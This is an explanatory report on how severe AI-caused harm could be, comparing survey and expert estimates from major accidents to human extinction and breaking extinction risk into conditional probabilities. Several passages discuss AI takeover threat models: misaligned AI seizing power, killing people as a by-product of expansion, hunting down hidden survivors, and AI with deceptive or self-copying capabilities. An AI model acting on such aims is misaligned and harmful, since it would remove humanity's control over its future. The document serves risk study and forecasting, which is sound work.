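# Whether AI-caused harm would be fatal to humanity

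## What "fatal", "catastrophic" and "moderate" harm mean

This report is about how much harm advanced AI would do if it went badly wrong, and in particular whether everyone would die. Much of the debate about AI risk is about the earlier question of whether anything will go wrong at all. The damage could be limited to hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, or AI could kill millions or hundreds of millions of people, or it could cause human extinction. Among people who expect serious AI accidents and attacks, many think extinction is very unlikely, while others think it is a real possibility.

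Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to pursue any kind of goal, and that some goals might require destroying humanity, on purpose or by accident. Official language tends to be vaguer. In July 2026 a United Nations panel of 40 scientists concluded that no one can currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as Shein (2026) reported in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*. "Catastrophic harm" could mean anything from a wrecked economy to human extinction. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of threats from asteroids to engineered viruses, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) calls total extinction "a very high bar" even for several disasters combined.

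The moderate-harm view is that AI may do serious damage but human extinction is very unlikely, because the damage would be contained, survivable or recoverable. "Moderate" here only means "short of extinction", so someone can hold this view and still expect a disaster worse than any war in history.

### Levels of severity

Researchers have drawn the lines between levels in different places, and a probability means little until one knows which line it refers to.

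The lowest threshold comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of highly accurate short-range forecasts). It defined a major harm event as anything AI-driven that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Respondents were mostly thinking of errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and of cyberattacks.

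In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set a far higher threshold for deaths. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts read one another's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers. The 272 participants rated 24 AI risks on a five-point scale. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

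The threshold of $100 billion marks the bottom level of harm in one survey and the top level in the other. It is set alongside 50 deaths in one case, which implies $2 billion per life, and 1 million deaths in the other, which implies $100,000 per life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. A high probability of "catastrophic" harm on this scale could therefore largely be a forecast of very expensive events that kill few people.

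The Forecasting Research Institute defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would be about 800 million people. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a lower threshold, proposed by Bostrom and Cirkovic, of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and says the term has no single crisp definition.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1–5% of the world's population. That is at least 17 times the Delphi study's threshold, but at most about half the 10% threshold. It is unclear whether any event in recorded history would meet the 10% threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on an earlier forecasting study by the same institute, points out that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades.

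Definitions of extinction also differ. The 2022 tournament mentioned earlier counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, write of "omnicidal" events, which kill all or almost all humans. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, uses a stricter test, under which every human must be dead within 300 years of an AI takeover, and because of it. If 3,000 people survived on a few islands, humanity would be extinct under the tournament's definition, but not under Redwood's unless they too died because of the takeover within the 300 years. The difference is small for most purposes, but it matters a good deal to arguments that a few survivors could start again.

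Disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future, doesn't fit naturally on a scale of deaths because in principle it could happen without any. People disagree about whether it should be called "moderate".

### Misalignment, takeover and existential catastrophe

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. It is dangerous because it may otherwise work extremely well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misalignment as one common category of AI risk, alongside misuse and structural risks. Misuse means that people turn a working system to harmful ends. Structural risks arise from the way AI changes relations between firms, states and people, and no single party is to blame for them.

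An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. Redwood Research excludes cases where the AIs got that power by paying or trading with humans and then largely kept their side of the bargain. If people sold control of the economy piece by piece, on terms the AIs honoured, they might end up just as powerless, but Redwood would not count this as a takeover.

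"Loss of control" is a looser phrase that is common in policy documents. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, writers who use the phrase typically have in mind a takeover by capable and misaligned AI. But a system can be out of control without taking over anything.

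Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than the "rapid progress" scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, where AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Many takeover stories assume superintelligence, but other routes to disaster don't require it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could become a source of existential risk without reaching human level in general. For example, a narrow system could help a terrorist group design a pathogen.

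Existential catastrophe is the broadest of these terms. It covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why philosophers wanted a concept wider than extinction. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce humanity to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning, or new technology might let a totalitarian regime take permanent control of the whole world. Humanity survives in both cases, but many analysts regard the result as comparably bad to extinction. The loss doesn't have to be certain, either. Greaves argues that a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown should still count.

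Forecasters need something they can measure, and "humanity's prospects" is hard to measure. One study therefore defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Jhrosenberg, one of the researchers, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that collapse meant world output staying below $1 trillion a year, or population staying below 1 million, for at least a million years. This definition is precise, but it would exclude an AI takeover that left half a billion people alive under AI rule and kept the world's factories running, even though humans would have lost their future in the ordinary sense.

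Readers need to know which of these meanings a figure for "existential risk from AI" uses, because the figure may include many futures in which people are still alive.

### Extinction as a product of two probabilities

For everyone to die in an AI catastrophe, two things have to be true: the catastrophe happens, and it kills everyone. So

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given catastrophe)

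The second factor is one measure of conditional severity, meaning how bad the outcome would be if a catastrophe or takeover happened.

Two imaginary forecasters, Ada and Bram, both put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe this century at 10%. Ada thinks such a catastrophe would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, so her probability of extinction is 10% × 50% = 5%. Bram thinks it would have a 5% chance, so his is 10% × 5% = 0.5%. They could agree about how fast AI will improve, how well companies will control it and how governments will behave before the catastrophe, and still give probabilities of extinction that differ tenfold.

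A third person, Cleo, thinks a catastrophe is only 1% likely but agrees with Ada that half of catastrophes would be fatal, so her answer is also 0.5%. Bram and Cleo would give a survey the same number for opposite reasons, and different evidence would change their estimates. Cleo's could rise tenfold if she learned that catastrophes are more likely than she thought. Bram already expects catastrophes, so only evidence that people could not survive them would change his mind.

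Forecasters also distinguish catastrophe from extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Conditional severity depends heavily on which event one conditions on. If Bram thinks a harm event of the 50-deaths kind is 60% likely, then his 0.5% chance of extinction means that less than 1% of such events would be fatal to humanity, although 5% of global catastrophes would be. If he also thinks that takeover is 2% likely and that all the extinction risk comes from takeover, then a quarter of takeovers would be fatal. Because all three figures describe the same beliefs, a person who says "AI disasters are almost never fatal" may agree with one who says "takeover is quite often fatal".

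Humanity could also, in principle, go extinct without any five-year period in which 10% of people die, for instance if an environmental change kept births below the replacement rate for centuries. The full probability of extinction therefore includes a second term, which is the chance of no global catastrophe multiplied by the chance of extinction in that case. This term is zero for sudden disasters, and most discussions ignore it.

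The first factor can be split further. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) writes the probability that a hazard causes extinction as p = c × g × e. Here c is the chance that the hazard gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe then outruns humanity's response and becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe overcomes humanity's resilience and ends in extinction. Halving any one of the three halves p, and a confident argument that one of them is tiny would be enough to show that the hazard is very unlikely to cause extinction.

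### Four claims behind moderate-harm views

People who think extinction very unlikely have different reasons for thinking so. Four claims do most of the work.

One argument is that AI will probably kill hundreds of people before it can kill hundreds of millions, and that people will react early enough to stop the greater harm. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected warning events to lead to protective mandates before deaths reached the 10% threshold. In the terms of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, this is a claim about prevention and response, that c or g is small.

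Another is that no means can reach everyone. People live in a very wide range of environments, and some are in submarines, in disaster shelters or among isolated peoples. Barring very bad luck, a hazard that kills everyone directly has to be everywhere at once, like a burst of gamma rays, or travel with people, like a virus, or seek them out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the last kind an agency risk and include hostile AI in it. Unlike a gamma-ray burst or a virus, an agent can foresee where people will hide.

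Another claim is that survivors would rebuild. If 99% of humanity died, about 80 million people would remain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether these survivors would recover or dwindle until a later disaster killed the rest.

The remaining claim is that an AI in control would have reason to spare people. Redwood Research accepts that AIs with effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping humans alive would take very little of such AIs' resources, so a slight motive might be enough. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a reason for a victorious AI to kill them: "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" None of the three defence layers corresponds to the claim that an AI would spare people, because the layers concern what people can do to protect themselves, and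 here their survival depends on what the AI wants.

A person may hold any one of these claims without the others. Redwood's essay assumes that AIs have already taken over, so early warnings have failed, and still concludes that literal extinction is unlikely. Someone else may expect no mercy from a misaligned AI but doubt that it would ever take over. The claim that survivors could rebuild is persuasive if the catastrophe is a pandemic that dies out, but very weak if an AI stays in control, because people can rebuild only if whatever defeated them is gone or lets them.

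Anyone arguing that a scenario would end in extinction has to refute every opposing claim that applies to it, which is a heavy burden. If terrorists use AI to make a pathogen, no AI is in control, so whether it would spare people is irrelevant. But to cause extinction, the pathogen must still escape early containment, reach everyone (or nearly everyone) and leave no group able to recover. After an AI takeover, the main questions are whether the AI would spare people and whether it could find them all.

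Anyone who holds the moderate-harm view also has to explain why AI would not lead to extinction by any of several routes. Critch and Tsimerman sort events that would kill all humans by who intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. They observe that human survival requires preventing all five kinds, so there must be at least one sound barrier on every route.

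The barriers may also fail together. Suppose that early response, isolation and recovery each fail one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all three would fail one time in a thousand. But an AI able to defeat a coordinated human response is probably better than average at finding people in hiding and keeping them from recovering. If isolation and recovery each fail half the time once early response has failed, all three fail one time in forty, or 25 times as often.

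## How likely experts think each level of harm is

Experts' probability estimates fall steeply as the harm gets worse. Forecasters surveyed in mid-2026 thought AI would more likely than not cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For human extinction, published estimates range from well under 1% to about 50%, depending heavily on who is answering and what the question covers.

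No single survey covers every level of harm, so the estimates have to come from several surveys with different harm thresholds, deadlines and kinds of respondent.

### Serious accidents and attacks

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, also included superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability of a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

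The public expects less of this kind of harm than experts do. Superforecasters rated it more likely than the experts did, although they have given far lower estimates than the experts for extinction.

Supposing that such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters gave it even odds of happening by 2035 and a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. For the median expert this works out at very roughly a 30% chance of a major harm event by 2035 and 15% by 2031. (These are only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give an exact median.)

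After infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, respondents most often named autonomous or AI-assisted military systems as a cause, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. None of these requires a misaligned AI, let alone an AI takeover, so a person could put the chance of a major harm event at 90% and still think AI will never come close to killing everyone.

Experts in Wave 9 also forecast financial losses from cyber-enabled crime. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in such losses in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The median expert expects the 2031 figure to be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In the rapid case, experts saw a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. That would be close to the $100 billion mark, but it would be the total from a year of separate crimes rather than the loss from one event.

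### More than a million deaths, or $100 billion

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, from the University of Queensland and MIT, covered a shorter period and a wider range of harms. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. They answered from September to November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people.

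The severity scale had five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. (A $50 billion loss had no level of its own, because "catastrophic" began at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues had raised that threshold after a pilot test, since some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year.)

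For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the five years to September 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" future, in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" future, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

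Under business as usual, the experts gave the highest probability of catastrophic harm to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design or copying itself to other machines. Their average estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%), followed by the concentration of power in a few hands at 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) and reckless competition between developers or states at 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%). False information, fifth on the study's list of the most severe risks, was at 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%). The intervals show how much the averages might have differed with another set of similar experts, but they don't account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

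AI misalignment was not among the five most severe risks, but this is a little misleading because the study ranked risks by their average severity on the five-point scale. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment at about 17%, higher than for false information. Misalignment's average severity was still lower, so they must also have put more weight on mild outcomes. They apparently thought misalignment could turn out to be either very bad or not much of a problem.

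With pragmatic mitigations, the figure for misalignment fell by 8 points to 9%. The figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%, by 10 and 9 points respectively, and the figure for competition fell by 10 points to 7%. No risk's figure fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so different experts may have had different policies in mind. They also can't tell whether the riskiest areas improved most because safeguards work better there or because there was more room to improve.

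Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. Adding these figures up would be a mistake because the risks overlap and would often happen together. For example, if people used AI to make a biological weapon, that event could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Nobody asked the experts for the chance that at least one of the risks happens.

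The scale also covers financial losses and damage to democracy, so the figures are not forecasts of mass death either. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question about democracy. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies, and the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of those eight will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That would be a very serious harm from AI progress, but it would not count under any of the death-based thresholds.

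### A tenth of humanity

In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe in each of two futures. In the "slow" one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" one, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe on this scale at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if progress is rapid. The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold, though from a very low base.

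Each of these estimates is conditional on a particular future, so the overall risk depends on how likely each future is. Someone who thought the two futures equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would get a 6% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100. Someone who was 90% sure of rapid progress would get 9.2%. Two people who accept the experts' figures could therefore still disagree about the total because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

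The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about global catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear wars and pandemics unrelated to AI. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The institute then calculated how much of each respondent's total risk estimate came from AI. The median expert's share was 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow and AI is only an assistant.

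Respondents disagreed about this share partly because they disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a disaster without it. Others rejected this and regarded the main non-AI dangers as large risks in their own right. For example, if a government used AI to plan a war that killed a billion people, the first group would be more inclined to attribute the deaths to AI.

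None of these figures is a forecast of extinction, because an event that killed 12% of humanity would meet the threshold but leave about 7 billion people alive.

### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

The figure that journalists quote most often comes from a different series of surveys, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, conducted among AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The general question asks how likely respondents think it is that AI progress will end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline for that outcome.

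For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The 1,321 who answered the general question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kauk, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. Answers varied widely, from 0% to 70% even without the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

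AI Impacts asked the question in three ways. In the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, it emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave it at least a 25% chance.

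The median therefore doubled in a year, while the mean rose by only about two points. This looks more like a shift among people with low or middling estimates than a general rise in alarm. The same researchers also came to expect powerful AI sooner. The year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans moved from 2047 in the 2023 survey to 2042.

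The answers were more than 18 months old when they came out, so they predate all developments in AI since the start of 2025. Portfolio also notes that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues that AI Impacts drew on. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result. Some researchers at these companies have given very high estimates, but they are not a random sample of their colleagues.

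The question behind the 10% figure covers both extinction and futures in which people live on without any power over what happens to them, but people often report the figure as if it were about extinction alone. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence, summed up the median view of these researchers as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The answers don't show how respondents divided their 10% between the two outcomes. A researcher who thought disempowerment 9.9% likely and extinction 0.1% likely would have given the same answer as one who thought extinction 10% likely and disempowerment impossible.

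People who work on AI safety give higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees, who are leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the study of existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was 2033. Most people don't go into this field unless they already think the danger is considerable, so the survey is a good guide to what the field's leaders believe but not to what AI researchers in general believe.

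The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe, using a similar definition with a deadline of 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the results. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and another group said far too little is known to estimate it.

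In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. These answers shouldn't count as additional expert opinion, since the models probably learned the figure from people, including from published surveys. But anyone who asks a chatbot about the danger will probably get an answer near 10%, and may conclude that experts agree on it.

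### Extinction alone

The best-known survey figures for extinction alone come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Experts and superforecasters estimated various risks to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

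These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT, and people who thought in 2022 that human-level AI was far away may well have changed their minds. The superforecasters of 2026 were slightly more confident than the experts that AI would cause a serious disaster, while those of 2022 put the chance that it would kill everyone at about an eighth of the experts' figure. The four years between the forecasts may explain some of this difference, but the two views are also consistent, since someone who has seen many technologies cause accidents, but none cause extinction, might hold both.

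Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing about 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%, well below the Delphi panel's estimates, which used a much lower threshold for catastrophe.

### What researchers said publicly in September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation prompted several prominent researchers to give probabilities for human extinction from AI. Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, but he didn't say how likely this was.

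Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing the alignment of AI systems, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He meant everyone dying, not disempowerment. A summary at the top of the article shortened the period to "this decade", which would leave only a few years. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an analysis of who controls the pace of AI development, adds that Hubinger thinks Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

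Hubinger's estimate is far higher than anything in the LEAP survey. Even in the rapid future, the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance by 2100 to an event that kills a tenth of humanity. Hubinger gave a higher chance to all of humanity dying by about 2036.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI, was more tentative. IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he told the BBC's Newsnight that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". His answer shouldn't be listed simply as 10%, because he was agreeing that the number was reasonable and might have agreed to 5% or 20% as well.

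SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports two more figures, both from video interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded with current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50% and compared it to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called an absurdly high number. Neither estimate has a stated time period, and a 50% chance of extinction over ten years would be much more alarming than the same chance over several centuries.

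Palisade doesn't claim that its interviewees are typical. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had published 12 of the 22 interviews it had filmed.

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Despite the headline, this statement is about losing control, and humans could lose control permanently without dying out. Christiano gave no number, and while many people would call a 1% chance of something this bad "meaningful", others would reserve the word for 20%.

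### Low estimates and refusals

Nearly all the people who made headlines in September were worried, and researchers who think extinction very unlikely tend not to publish a percentage. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is probably the best-known sceptic. He has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, and TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will stand between people and the information they receive. He therefore expects a harm that the Delphi panel would recognise as severe, but he doesn't expect it to come from the AI itself.

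In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls it irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone. His main reason is that nobody has shown that AI can keep improving itself without people, or invent new concepts and theories as great scientists have. He doubts that superintelligence is coming, at least in the foreseeable future, and this doubt has little to do with whether humans would survive it.

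Some people refuse to give a percentage for the opposite reason. IBTimes includes among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. They claim that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. Because this claim is conditional, someone could accept it completely and still put the overall chance of extinction at 5%, if they thought it 95% likely that nobody will build such a system that way.

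Many researchers give low estimates, even though these are absent from the press. About half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave less than 10%, even though the question included disempowerment as well as extinction. The most precise low figure for extinction alone is still the superforecasters' 0.38% from 2022.

Other surveys have asked researchers what worries them rather than how likely they think it is. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of AI researchers named an existential threat from out-of-control AI as their main worry. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Portfolio, which puts the number of researchers surveyed at more than 4,000, points out that this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results. A person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still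 worry more about deepfakes from day to day.

The AI Impacts respondents show the same pattern. When they rated scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. That is still nearly half of them, for a scenario that many people regard as science fiction.

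More recently, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, asking whether a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within the next five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% thought this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be fairly good or very good for humanity in the long run, and only 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad. The survey is better evidence of widespread concern than of any particular probability, because "plausible" is a weak word and "major risk" could mean harm short of extinction.

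National security professionals seem to be uneasy too. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, surveyed a group that included former senior US officials and retired generals and admirals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. That answer depends on how much risk a person finds acceptable, so someone who thinks the risk is only 1% could easily give it.

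### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main numerical estimates in order of severity. Each figure from the Delphi study is an average for a single risk. The other survey figures are medians unless noted otherwise.

| Outcome | Who estimated it, and when | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | By 2050 | Experts 62%; superforecasters 70%; public 35% |
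| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Saeri and colleagues, late 2025: dangerous capabilities | To September 2030 | 21.5%; 12% with mitigations |
| Same | Saeri and colleagues, late 2025: AI misalignment | To September 2030 | About 17%; 9% with mitigations |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, slow AI progress | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, May–June 2026 | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
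| More than 10% of humanity dies, rapid AI progress | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, May–June 2026 | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | None given | 5%; mean 16.2% |
| Same | AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | None given | 10%; mean 18.3% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Before 2100 | 25%; mean 34% |
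| Extinction alone | 2022 tournament | By 2100 | AI experts 3%; superforecasters 0.38% |
| Extinction alone | Hubinger, September 2026 (L.A. Times) | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Extinction alone | Hinton, September 2026 (IBTimes) | Within a decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Extinction alone | Nanda and Irving, September 2026 (SMARTmania) | None given | At least 10%; about half |

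## How far the estimates can be trusted

Some of these estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Much of the difference arises because the groups answered different questions. The rest is real disagreement, and so far there is little evidence about whose judgement is better.

### Thresholds and wording

The Delphi study and the 2022 tournament produced forecasts for 2030 that seem to conflict. The Delphi experts gave most of the risks on their list roughly a 10–20% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. The top of the Delphi range, 20%, is nearly 60 times the AI experts' median and 2,000 times the superforecasters' median.

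A catastrophe in the tournament had to kill about 800 million people, while the Delphi study required only 1 million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, even with no deaths. A single very bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. Someone could consistently think AI has a 15% chance of causing a loss that large by 2030 and a 0.1% chance of killing 800 million people.

The thresholds probably explain most of the gap, but the two studies differ in other ways too. The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the Delphi experts answered in late 2025. The Delphi figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the tournament's are medians. The Delphi format may also matter, because experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would have put 20% on "catastrophic",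 which is close to the panel's highest average of 21.5%. That is a reason not to read much into the exact numbers, though it doesn't show that the experts were guessing. Saeri and colleagues describe the Delphi figures as a summary of what experts believe rather than as calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

The main question in the AI Impacts surveys covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so it is impossible to tell from the answers how many respondents expect everyone to die. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methodology. She chose the broad wording to include futures in which some people are alive but humanity has effectively ended. She adds that some respondents described other outcomes in their comments, which is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small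 part of the total. If a fifth of a researcher's 10% is for extinction and the rest is for disempowerment, that researcher puts the chance of extinction at 2%, which is lower than the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave.

Small changes in wording can also change the answers substantially. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, but 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI. The second case is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent.

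The same survey produced an even larger inconsistency about timing. The researchers expected AI to match humans on all tasks by 2047 but to automate all human labour only by 2116, 69 years later. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, which points out the gap, concludes that the respondents weren't thinking carefully. At the very least, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys may come from the wording alone.

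### How often a catastrophe would be fatal

The Forecasting Research Institute asked tournament participants about catastrophe and extinction separately, so their answers can be used to estimate how likely they thought a catastrophe would be to cause extinction. If extinction only happens through a catastrophe, this is the probability of extinction divided by the probability of catastrophe. For AI in the period to 2100, the result is 25% for AI experts (3% ÷ 12%) and about 18% for superforecasters (0.38% ÷ 2.13%). The table compares these figures with the same calculation for other dangers.

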